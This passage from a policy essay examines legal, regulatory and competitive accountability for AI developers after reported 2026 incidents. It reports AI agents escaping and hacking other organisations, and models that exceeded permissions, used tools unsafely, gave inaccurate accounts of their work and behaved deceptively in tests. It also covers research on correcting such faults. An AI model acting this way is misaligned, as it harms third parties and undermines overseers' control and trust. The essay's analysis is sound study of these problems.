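Legislators could instead make carelessness a crime, as they have for pollution. Under the American Clean Water Act, a person can go to prison for negligently discharging oil into a river. Edward Hanousek supervised a quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway. In 1994, while he was at home, a worker's digger struck an unprotected pipeline and oil poured into the Skagway River. His sentence included six months in prison, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999.

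An offence of negligently letting an AI agent escape would work in much the same way, but it would also apply to individuals, whom a corporate fine does not punish. The strongest reason for caution is that it could discourage disclosure. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach when it might have kept quiet. Engineers who could go to prison for carelessness would be less willing to report an escape, and their lawyers would advise them to say nothing. A legislature could limit the offence to people who ignored a known danger or concealed an incident, so that prompt reporting remained the safer choice.

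### When an executive is personally liable

On 1 June, before the attack, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally over the dangers of ChatGPT. The suit makes ten claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida is asking for damages, the return of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, four times the California figure.

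Florida also wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent (EPIC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). So far the case has produced a dispute over which court should hear it. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

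American courts generally hold an executive liable only if he took part in the wrongdoing or had the power to control it, so being chief executive is not enough to make Altman liable. To get money from him for deception, the state will usually also have to show that he knew, or should have known, that the statements were misleading.

Florida addresses this test with an allegation that OpenAI gave the model GPT-4o a one-week evaluation and that when safety staff demanded more time, "Altman personally overruled them", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If true, this would show that he controlled the testing. Florida would still need to connect that decision with what OpenAI told the public, because an executive can make a bad decision about a product without lying about it.

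California's complaint names no individuals but includes 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later, once the evidence shows who did what. California could therefore use OpenAI's internal records to add the company's managers as defendants.

Shareholders could also sue the directors of OpenAI Group. It is a Delaware company, and directors of Delaware companies can be liable to the company if they make no real effort to oversee its most important risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. These cases are hard to win, because the shareholder must show bad faith and not just poor judgement, but a board that never discussed how to contain hacking agents would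 risk liability. Any damages would go to OpenAI Group, so Hugging Face would receive nothing.

Criminal law sometimes goes further. John Park ran a supermarket chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees when inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction under food-safety law because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. His fine was only $250. Courts apply this doctrine mainly to laws on food, medicines and similar threats to public health. To extend it to AI, Congress would have to write it into law.

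British banking regulation avoids much of the argument over who is responsible by deciding in advance. Each important function at a bank must have a named senior manager, whom regulators can fine for failing to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not reach their accounts. Regulators later fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready. An AI developer could similarly name a manager responsible for containing its agents. The rule would cost little to follow and would greatly reduce the problem of many hands inside the company, though a manager with no power to delay a test might become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she could not prevent.

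### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the broad models that products like ChatGPT run on. It can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw it.

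The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On revenue of $70 billion, 3% would be $2.1 billion. That is more than any amount in the California table, and the Commission would not need to count violations to reach it. However, the Act uses turnover in the previous financial year, which would be a good deal lower for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

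The fine also applies to a company that fails to answer an information request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. This gives the Commission an advantage over Bonta. He alleges that OpenAI stonewalled his subpoenas, but he has to persuade a judge to make it answer, and the penalties he seeks are for unfair competition. The Commission could fine OpenAI for an inadequate answer alone, although OpenAI could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

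The Commission's authority over the July attack is less certain. Its enforcement powers began about three weeks afterwards, so OpenAI could object to a fine for earlier conduct. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that one of the models involved had not been released, and OpenAI might claim that the exclusion covers that model. The Commission could answer that a released model also took part, and that the test was happening in real-world conditions once it reached another company's computers.

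The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them firmly. Ordering a popular model off the European market would be its most powerful sanction against a developer, but it would also cut off every European business that had built a product on that model. Demanding the full list of incidents would not harm those businesses, and it could reveal many more than the 27 that OpenAI has made public.

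## How competition and lobbying weaken accountability

A fine deters an AI company only if it is larger than what the company would gain by getting ahead of its rivals. A simple game between two companies, A and B, shows how large the fine has to be. Each company decides whether to develop its next model carefully or fast, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

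| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A earns one unit more by going fast in either case, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had been careful.

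A penalty for going fast reverses this if it is certain to be imposed and is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a fast company earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, while a careful company earns 3 and 1. Both companies now choose care, so neither pays the penalty, and each earns more than it did without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that requires care, even though it would never choose care on its own.

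Real penalties are uncertain and slow. If only 24% of harms lead to a consequence, as in the illustration with four steps at 70%, the penalty has to exceed 1 / 0.24, or about 4.2. If it also arrives three years late, and managers discount future money by 20% a year, it has to exceed

1.2³ / 0.24 = 7.2

A rival abroad may face no penalty. Suppose the penalty of 1.5 applies only to A. Then A is careful, B goes fast, and A earns 1 instead of the 2 it would have earned without the law. American companies have this case in mind when they warn that regulation would help China.

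### More rivals, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended the idea to any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

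Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

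*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe and lowers the risk with five to 60%.

The risk increases when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak or has a close rival cuts more corners. Extra teams usually increase the risk too, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking.

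Each team in this model chooses once and can't react to the others. Real companies can watch each other and change course, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls more flexible responses.

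Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic did not want to earn less than a rival by being more careful.

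The policy also claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) partly supports that claim. In Gan's model, three companies race through the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that slowed all three equally would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears, but the pause does not increase the risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so his results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

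Anthropic did not break its word by revising key commitments in its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that the policy had always allowed this if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer concedes that it had been easy to think the policy was more binding. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the new version four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but a developer can remove a commitment it no longer wants before the audit.

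### The pauses of 2026

The events after the July attack on Hugging Face are harder to explain with the simple game. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, Axios reported in August, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model.

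Amodei's September essay called on the whole industry to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

Self-interest can explain the pauses, because a company benefits from stopping a dangerous process until it has fixed it, whatever its rivals do. A company loses money, staff time and goodwill when it has an accident, so the fear of another one discourages it from moving fast. OpenAI was already facing investigators and paying for its search for old incidents. Its pauses followed its own failures, and the August ones were short. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the large run.

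The risk of a shared disaster could explain why executives asked everyone to slow down together. Suppose companies A and B each get a payoff of 3 if both are careful, and the risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, for racing together from 2 to 1.2, and for being the only careful company from 1 to 0.5. If B is careful, A now prefers to be careful, because 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 1.2 is more than 0.5. Each company wants to do whatever the other does, so it needs assurance that the other will be careful too.

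Hassabis and Amodei described this position in January 2026, before any of the attacks. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking companies could hold back from racing. In their model, a disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At a middling risk, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on the companies' expectations. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable.

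Secrecy makes such restraint fragile. Return to the first table and suppose the companies play it every month. Each stays careful until it sees the other go fast, and then goes fast for good. A company that cheats gains 1 in every month before its rival notices and loses 1 in every month afterwards. If it values each month at 80% of the one before, and its rival takes *m* months to notice, it stays honest only if

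0.8^*m* ≥ 0.5

This holds for three months (0.51) but not for four (0.41). Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that companies have more reason to cheat if they can hide new capabilities until release. Outside evaluators and incident reports could therefore help companies trust one another as well as inform the public. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' work, because their teams learn who is ahead, whereas here a company learns whether its rival is keeping a bargain.

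*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which companies race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out in each company's calculation. The two views differ over whether one company's restraint can prevent the disaster. Stopping might save both companies if the rival would notice and follow, but it saves nothing if the rival would cause the disaster anyway.

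Limited experimental evidence suggests that people in a race take more risks when their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, but unsafe moves also raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Players chose unsafe moves more often after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. There was no detectable difference between the 60% and 90% versions. The researchers found the effect of the opponent's moves only after their preregistered predictions had failed, and players risked only their own winnings, so the finding needs repeating.

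The signatories of the September appeals gave up nothing by signing. The White House Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much by speeding up as it would without the accord.

### Victims, governments and investors

A victim that depends on the AI industry, as Hugging Face does, may not want to sue an AI company. Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for complete records of what its agents had done and for "$100 million worth of computing power" for researchers to build defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). These requests might have helped the public more than damages would, since private settlements often keep the evidence secret. But OpenAI was free to refuse them, and without a lawsuit no judge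 had to decide what care a company owes to strangers its agents might attack.

The Next Web reported on 3 September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Delangue had made his choice five weeks earlier, and there is no evidence that the sale influenced it. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, though, any decision to sue would belong to a company that sells chips to OpenAI and might hesitate to take a customer to court.

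Governments also have divided interests. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the White House, in its March 2026 legislative framework, asks Congress to stop states from acting against a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear losing to a rival country might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, and that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

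The government is also a customer of AI companies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official who relies on a model may not want a regulator to withdraw it.

Political support can also protect an executive from his own board. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a national-security scandal. Lau and colleagues write that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its members. Bovens would count a board as a forum, and the president helped reverse a consequence this one had accepted, Huang's resignation.

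Investors can push an AI company towards accountability or away from it, and nobody has measured which pressure is stronger. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing by 10 November, according to a headline alongside EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A company preparing to sell shares wants to show fast growth, which a long pause would disrupt. It also has to describe its main risks accurately, because American securities law makes it liable for a serious misstatement in its listing documents, even without proof of fault. Shareholders misled about an AI company's accidents could therefore have an easier legal claim than the people hurt in those accidents.

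### Election money

Money from the AI industry funded two opposing campaigns in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First wanted stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

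| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. It did help defeat Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores blamed the industry's money, but Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him. His defeat may still frighten other legislators, because writing an AI law brought him $8 million of opposition spending.

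It also hurt the winners. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would give no more. Both networks largely stayed out of the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. AI was unpopular by then, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said it would do society more harm than good.

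Campaign spending doesn't guarantee that a politician will side with the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. But a few friendly legislators in key positions can stop or weaken a federal bill, because it has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto.

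### Liability shields

Some companies have also sought protection from lawsuits. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield the largest developers from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

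A safe harbour like this has a respectable purpose, since companies publish more if they get something in return, as pilots do for reporting mistakes to NASA. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower federal proposal, the RISE Act, in 2025. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish how their models work and where they fail.

The Illinois bill offered developers far more protection from liability than their obligations under it justified. A developer that was merely careless would owe nothing for a disaster, even if it could afford to pay. In the two-company game, the bill would remove most of the penalty for going fast. Lummis's bill at least leaves a trained person to check the output, but the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions show that this check can be weak.

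### Fifty sets of rules or one

The industry's largest campaign has been for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The case for it is serious. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly train a separate one for each state. So if California sets the strictest rule, every American lives under it, though only Californians elected the people who wrote it. State laws can also conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a December panel that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

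Differing state rules also favour big companies. If, hypothetically, complying with each state's law cost $200,000, complying in all fifty states would cost $10 million. OpenAI earns that in little more than an hour, but that cost could bankrupt a start-up. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Risks such as AI-assisted attacks on power grids also cross state lines and require expertise that few states have.

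CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, so the rest of its argument is stronger without it.

The heaviest duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they don't fall on start-ups, contrary to what the industry says. The three laws are also similar, and a developer can usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. Where two duties conflict, there is a strong case for a federal rule to settle the conflict, but that doesn't justify cancelling every state law.

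Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was no evidence AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter but fears a freeze on state laws while the technology changes. At the December panel, he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A single national standard would be a reasonable exchange for state laws if it were strong and Congress kept it up to date, but Congress has not yet passed one.

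### Pressure without a statute

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law, as Butler argues, but lawsuits and lost funding can make it expensive for a state to keep one.

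Colorado and Utah retreated on AI regulation without a court ruling against them. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC says the new version drops important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House then called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

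### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Congress took up the question again in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software trade groups, BSA and ITIC, supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, objected to its preemption clause. Leading the Future had backed Obernolte in his primary.

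Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, complaining that the draft turned the existing floor on state law into a ceiling. The difference affects every duty in the bill. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, a ceiling would mean New York could no longer require a report within 72 hours. A floor would let New York keep that deadline but would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

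The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version that replaces this bar with a floor, which protects stronger state laws but leaves companies with much of the variation in state law they complain about. Courts would probably also have to decide which of two different laws is "more protective". Obernolte has not agreed to the new version, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

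Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a more ambitious bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. Developers could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Blocking a release could prevent a disaster that no company could pay for, which lawsuits can't do, so that power might justify overriding many state laws. But the design requirement would be worth much less to victims if only the federal government could enforce it.

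The elections made stricter rules more likely, but they are still unlikely to pass soon. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that they are preparing bills on independent testing and on when AI companies are liable for harm. To pass them, Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

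States face fewer obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, who unseated a state senator in June, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027. Most of the duties the bill would place on developers fall within the three subjects that the original Section 9(b) would have barred states from regulating.

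## Are the non-technical problems harder than the technical ones?

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues showed how to make auditors more honest, but no legislature has yet applied the main part of their reform to AI companies. Making auditors more honest is hard because those who could adopt a known solution haven't. Guaranteeing that an AI agent will stay within its permissions is hard because nobody knows how. Deciding whether OpenAI should read private conversations to look for future gunmen is hard because people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

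People who say the human problems of AI are harder than the technical ones may mean any of these three difficulties. Engineers also face all three, which makes the comparison less clear than it sounds.

| Why it is hard | For engineers | For legislators and managers |
|---|---|---|
| No known solution | Guaranteeing that an agent stays within its permissions | Enforcing a slowdown between rival countries that hide their research from each other |
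| A known solution that those in charge have not adopted | Restricting an agent's login, as the hotel chain could have done | Auditors whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays |
| No agreement on what counts as a solution | Deciding which medical questions a model should answer | Deciding how much privacy to give up to prevent a shooting |

### The case that the human problems are harder

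In *AI Governance* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the gravest risks from AI as externalities. He thought building the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, was "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. He warned that without such institutions, getting through safely might take a "technical miracle".

This claim is about which problems matter most, and concluding that the human problems are harder would require further premises. The claim also relies on a broad definition of institutions. If they include whatever gets companies to fund safety research and wait for the results, then good institutions will produce the technical solutions too, provided that engineers can find them in time.

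One reason to think the non-technical problems are harder is that engineers learn faster from their mistakes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that tried roughly 150 ways of correcting one fault in a model within two days. Duflo and colleagues needed two years to test one package of changes to audits. At that rate, testing 150 packages one after another would take 300 years. Some technical faults also take a long time to become apparent, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large.

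Another premise is that a remedy may hurt the people who must adopt it. An engineer who makes a model lie less will meet little resistance, because customers want honest answers, but a legislator who wants a public body to choose an AI company's auditor has to overcome the company's opposition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to defeat even well-meaning managers. They argue that a company that keeps people closely supervising its AI systems will fall behind one that doesn't, and that those who resist the pressure to cut supervision will eventually be replaced by those who give in.

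Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat owners, mines and airlines once competed by neglecting safety. They call such races "highly amenable to well-understood regulatory interventions", because they end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of their carelessness. They also think safety has been good for business in self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

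Their examples show that regulation can end a race, but it can be slow. Congress passed a weak law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and didn't pass an effective one until 1852, after explosions had killed thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that social media went differently from transport. People can usually tell when a car has failed, but researchers still argue about how much harm a recommendation algorithm does. A database wiped by an AI resembles a car crash, while a delusion that a chatbot may have fed for months is more like the harm that critics attribute to social media.

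They see little reason for countries to compete in ways that lead to accidents, because a country that tolerates careless use of AI will mostly hurt itself, as with nuclear power. They were writing about products in use, but at least some accidents during development cross borders. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into an Australian government website during the company's own research.

Disagreement about aims is another reason to think the human problems are harder. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in 1973 that problems of public policy are "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems of mathematics or chess. Chess players all know what checkmate is, but the people affected by a new motorway disagree about what problem it should solve, so nobody can say for certain when the planners have succeeded. The motorway's effects also go on for decades,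 so no test of it can be final. The planners can't try it out without risking harm either, because a motorway that turns out badly has already destroyed people's homes.

Some disputes about AI are wicked in this sense. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is, and they think compromise often won't help. For example, if developers let anyone download powerful models, no small group of companies can control the technology, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be uncontrollable. A policy that reduces one of these dangers increases the other.

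Many accountability problems, however, don't come from disagreement about aims. Nobody argues that auditors should invent their readings, so such disagreement can't explain why legislators have ignored the Gujarat reform, but the interests of the audited companies might.

Finally, a system that reliably obeys its operator will also obey harmful instructions. If the linen agent did exactly what the hotel chain told it to, the chain could use it to underpay every supplier by 1%. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than people did.

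Kulveit and colleagues apply this point to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of the American economy, and workers spend much of it on things they want. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly. They write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

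*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that human labour will become unnecessary and expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI systems. The absence of a plan is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because hardly anyone has yet tried to stop gradual disempowerment. There is no record of failed attempts like the one that shows how hard it was to get rid of asbestos.

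### The case that the technical problems are harder

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

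This failure seems to come more from the difficulty of the task than from a lack of incentives. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and after the attack on Hugging Face it had strong reasons to keep its agents under control. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult jobs instead of giving up. An agent that is good at getting round obstacles may treat the limits placed on it as obstacles too. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the right balance remains difficult to find.

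The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The Next Web reports that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testing alone can't provide a guarantee. If an agent exceeds its permissions in a fraction *p* of jobs, the chance that *n* independent test jobs reveal no violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of one in 10,000 and 30,000 tests, that is

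0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A developer needs about 30,000 jobs without a violation to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher with 95% confidence. It has to start again whenever it changes the model, and the result covers only jobs like the ones it tested. Anthropic admits in its assessment of its own models' hacking incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says that reliably finding the most worrying behaviours before release is still challenging.

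Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that a system must do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a bad system will fail early and its makers will redesign it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description, but the attack on Hugging Face does not, because those agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

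If no company knows how to comply with a rule, penalties can do only a limited amount of good. In Shavell's model, if no precaution that a developer can buy makes an accident less likely, it has only one decision left, whether to release the model. A developer that expects to gain *V* from the release, and to pay for a harm *L* that has probability *p*, goes ahead if

*V* > *pL*

A company that faces a 2% chance of having to pay for a $1 billion harm will release any model worth more than $20 million to it. Multiplying the damages by ten raises that threshold to $200 million but doesn't make the model any safer. Keeping a model off the market may still be right, as it probably was with GPT-6.1 Astra. The prospect of damages also gives companies a reason to pay for research into better precautions.

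Some precautions nearly always help. The linen supplier would still have its invoices if the agent's login had not allowed deletions, however the model behaved. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend borrowing measures from other kinds of engineering, such as minimal access rights, automatic cut-outs and actions that people can reverse. These may be enough for a hotel chain, but they are less reassuring for a model that can find new security flaws. OpenAI knows far more about containing agents than a hotel chain does, yet its agents escaped in July and September.

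### Ten faults that AI agents reduced

Chen and colleagues give more reason for optimism about the technical problems. They set teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic.

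Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and had to describe it in writing before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

The score for each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. A model that started at 0.4 and reached 0.7, where 1 is perfect, had closed

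(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 50%

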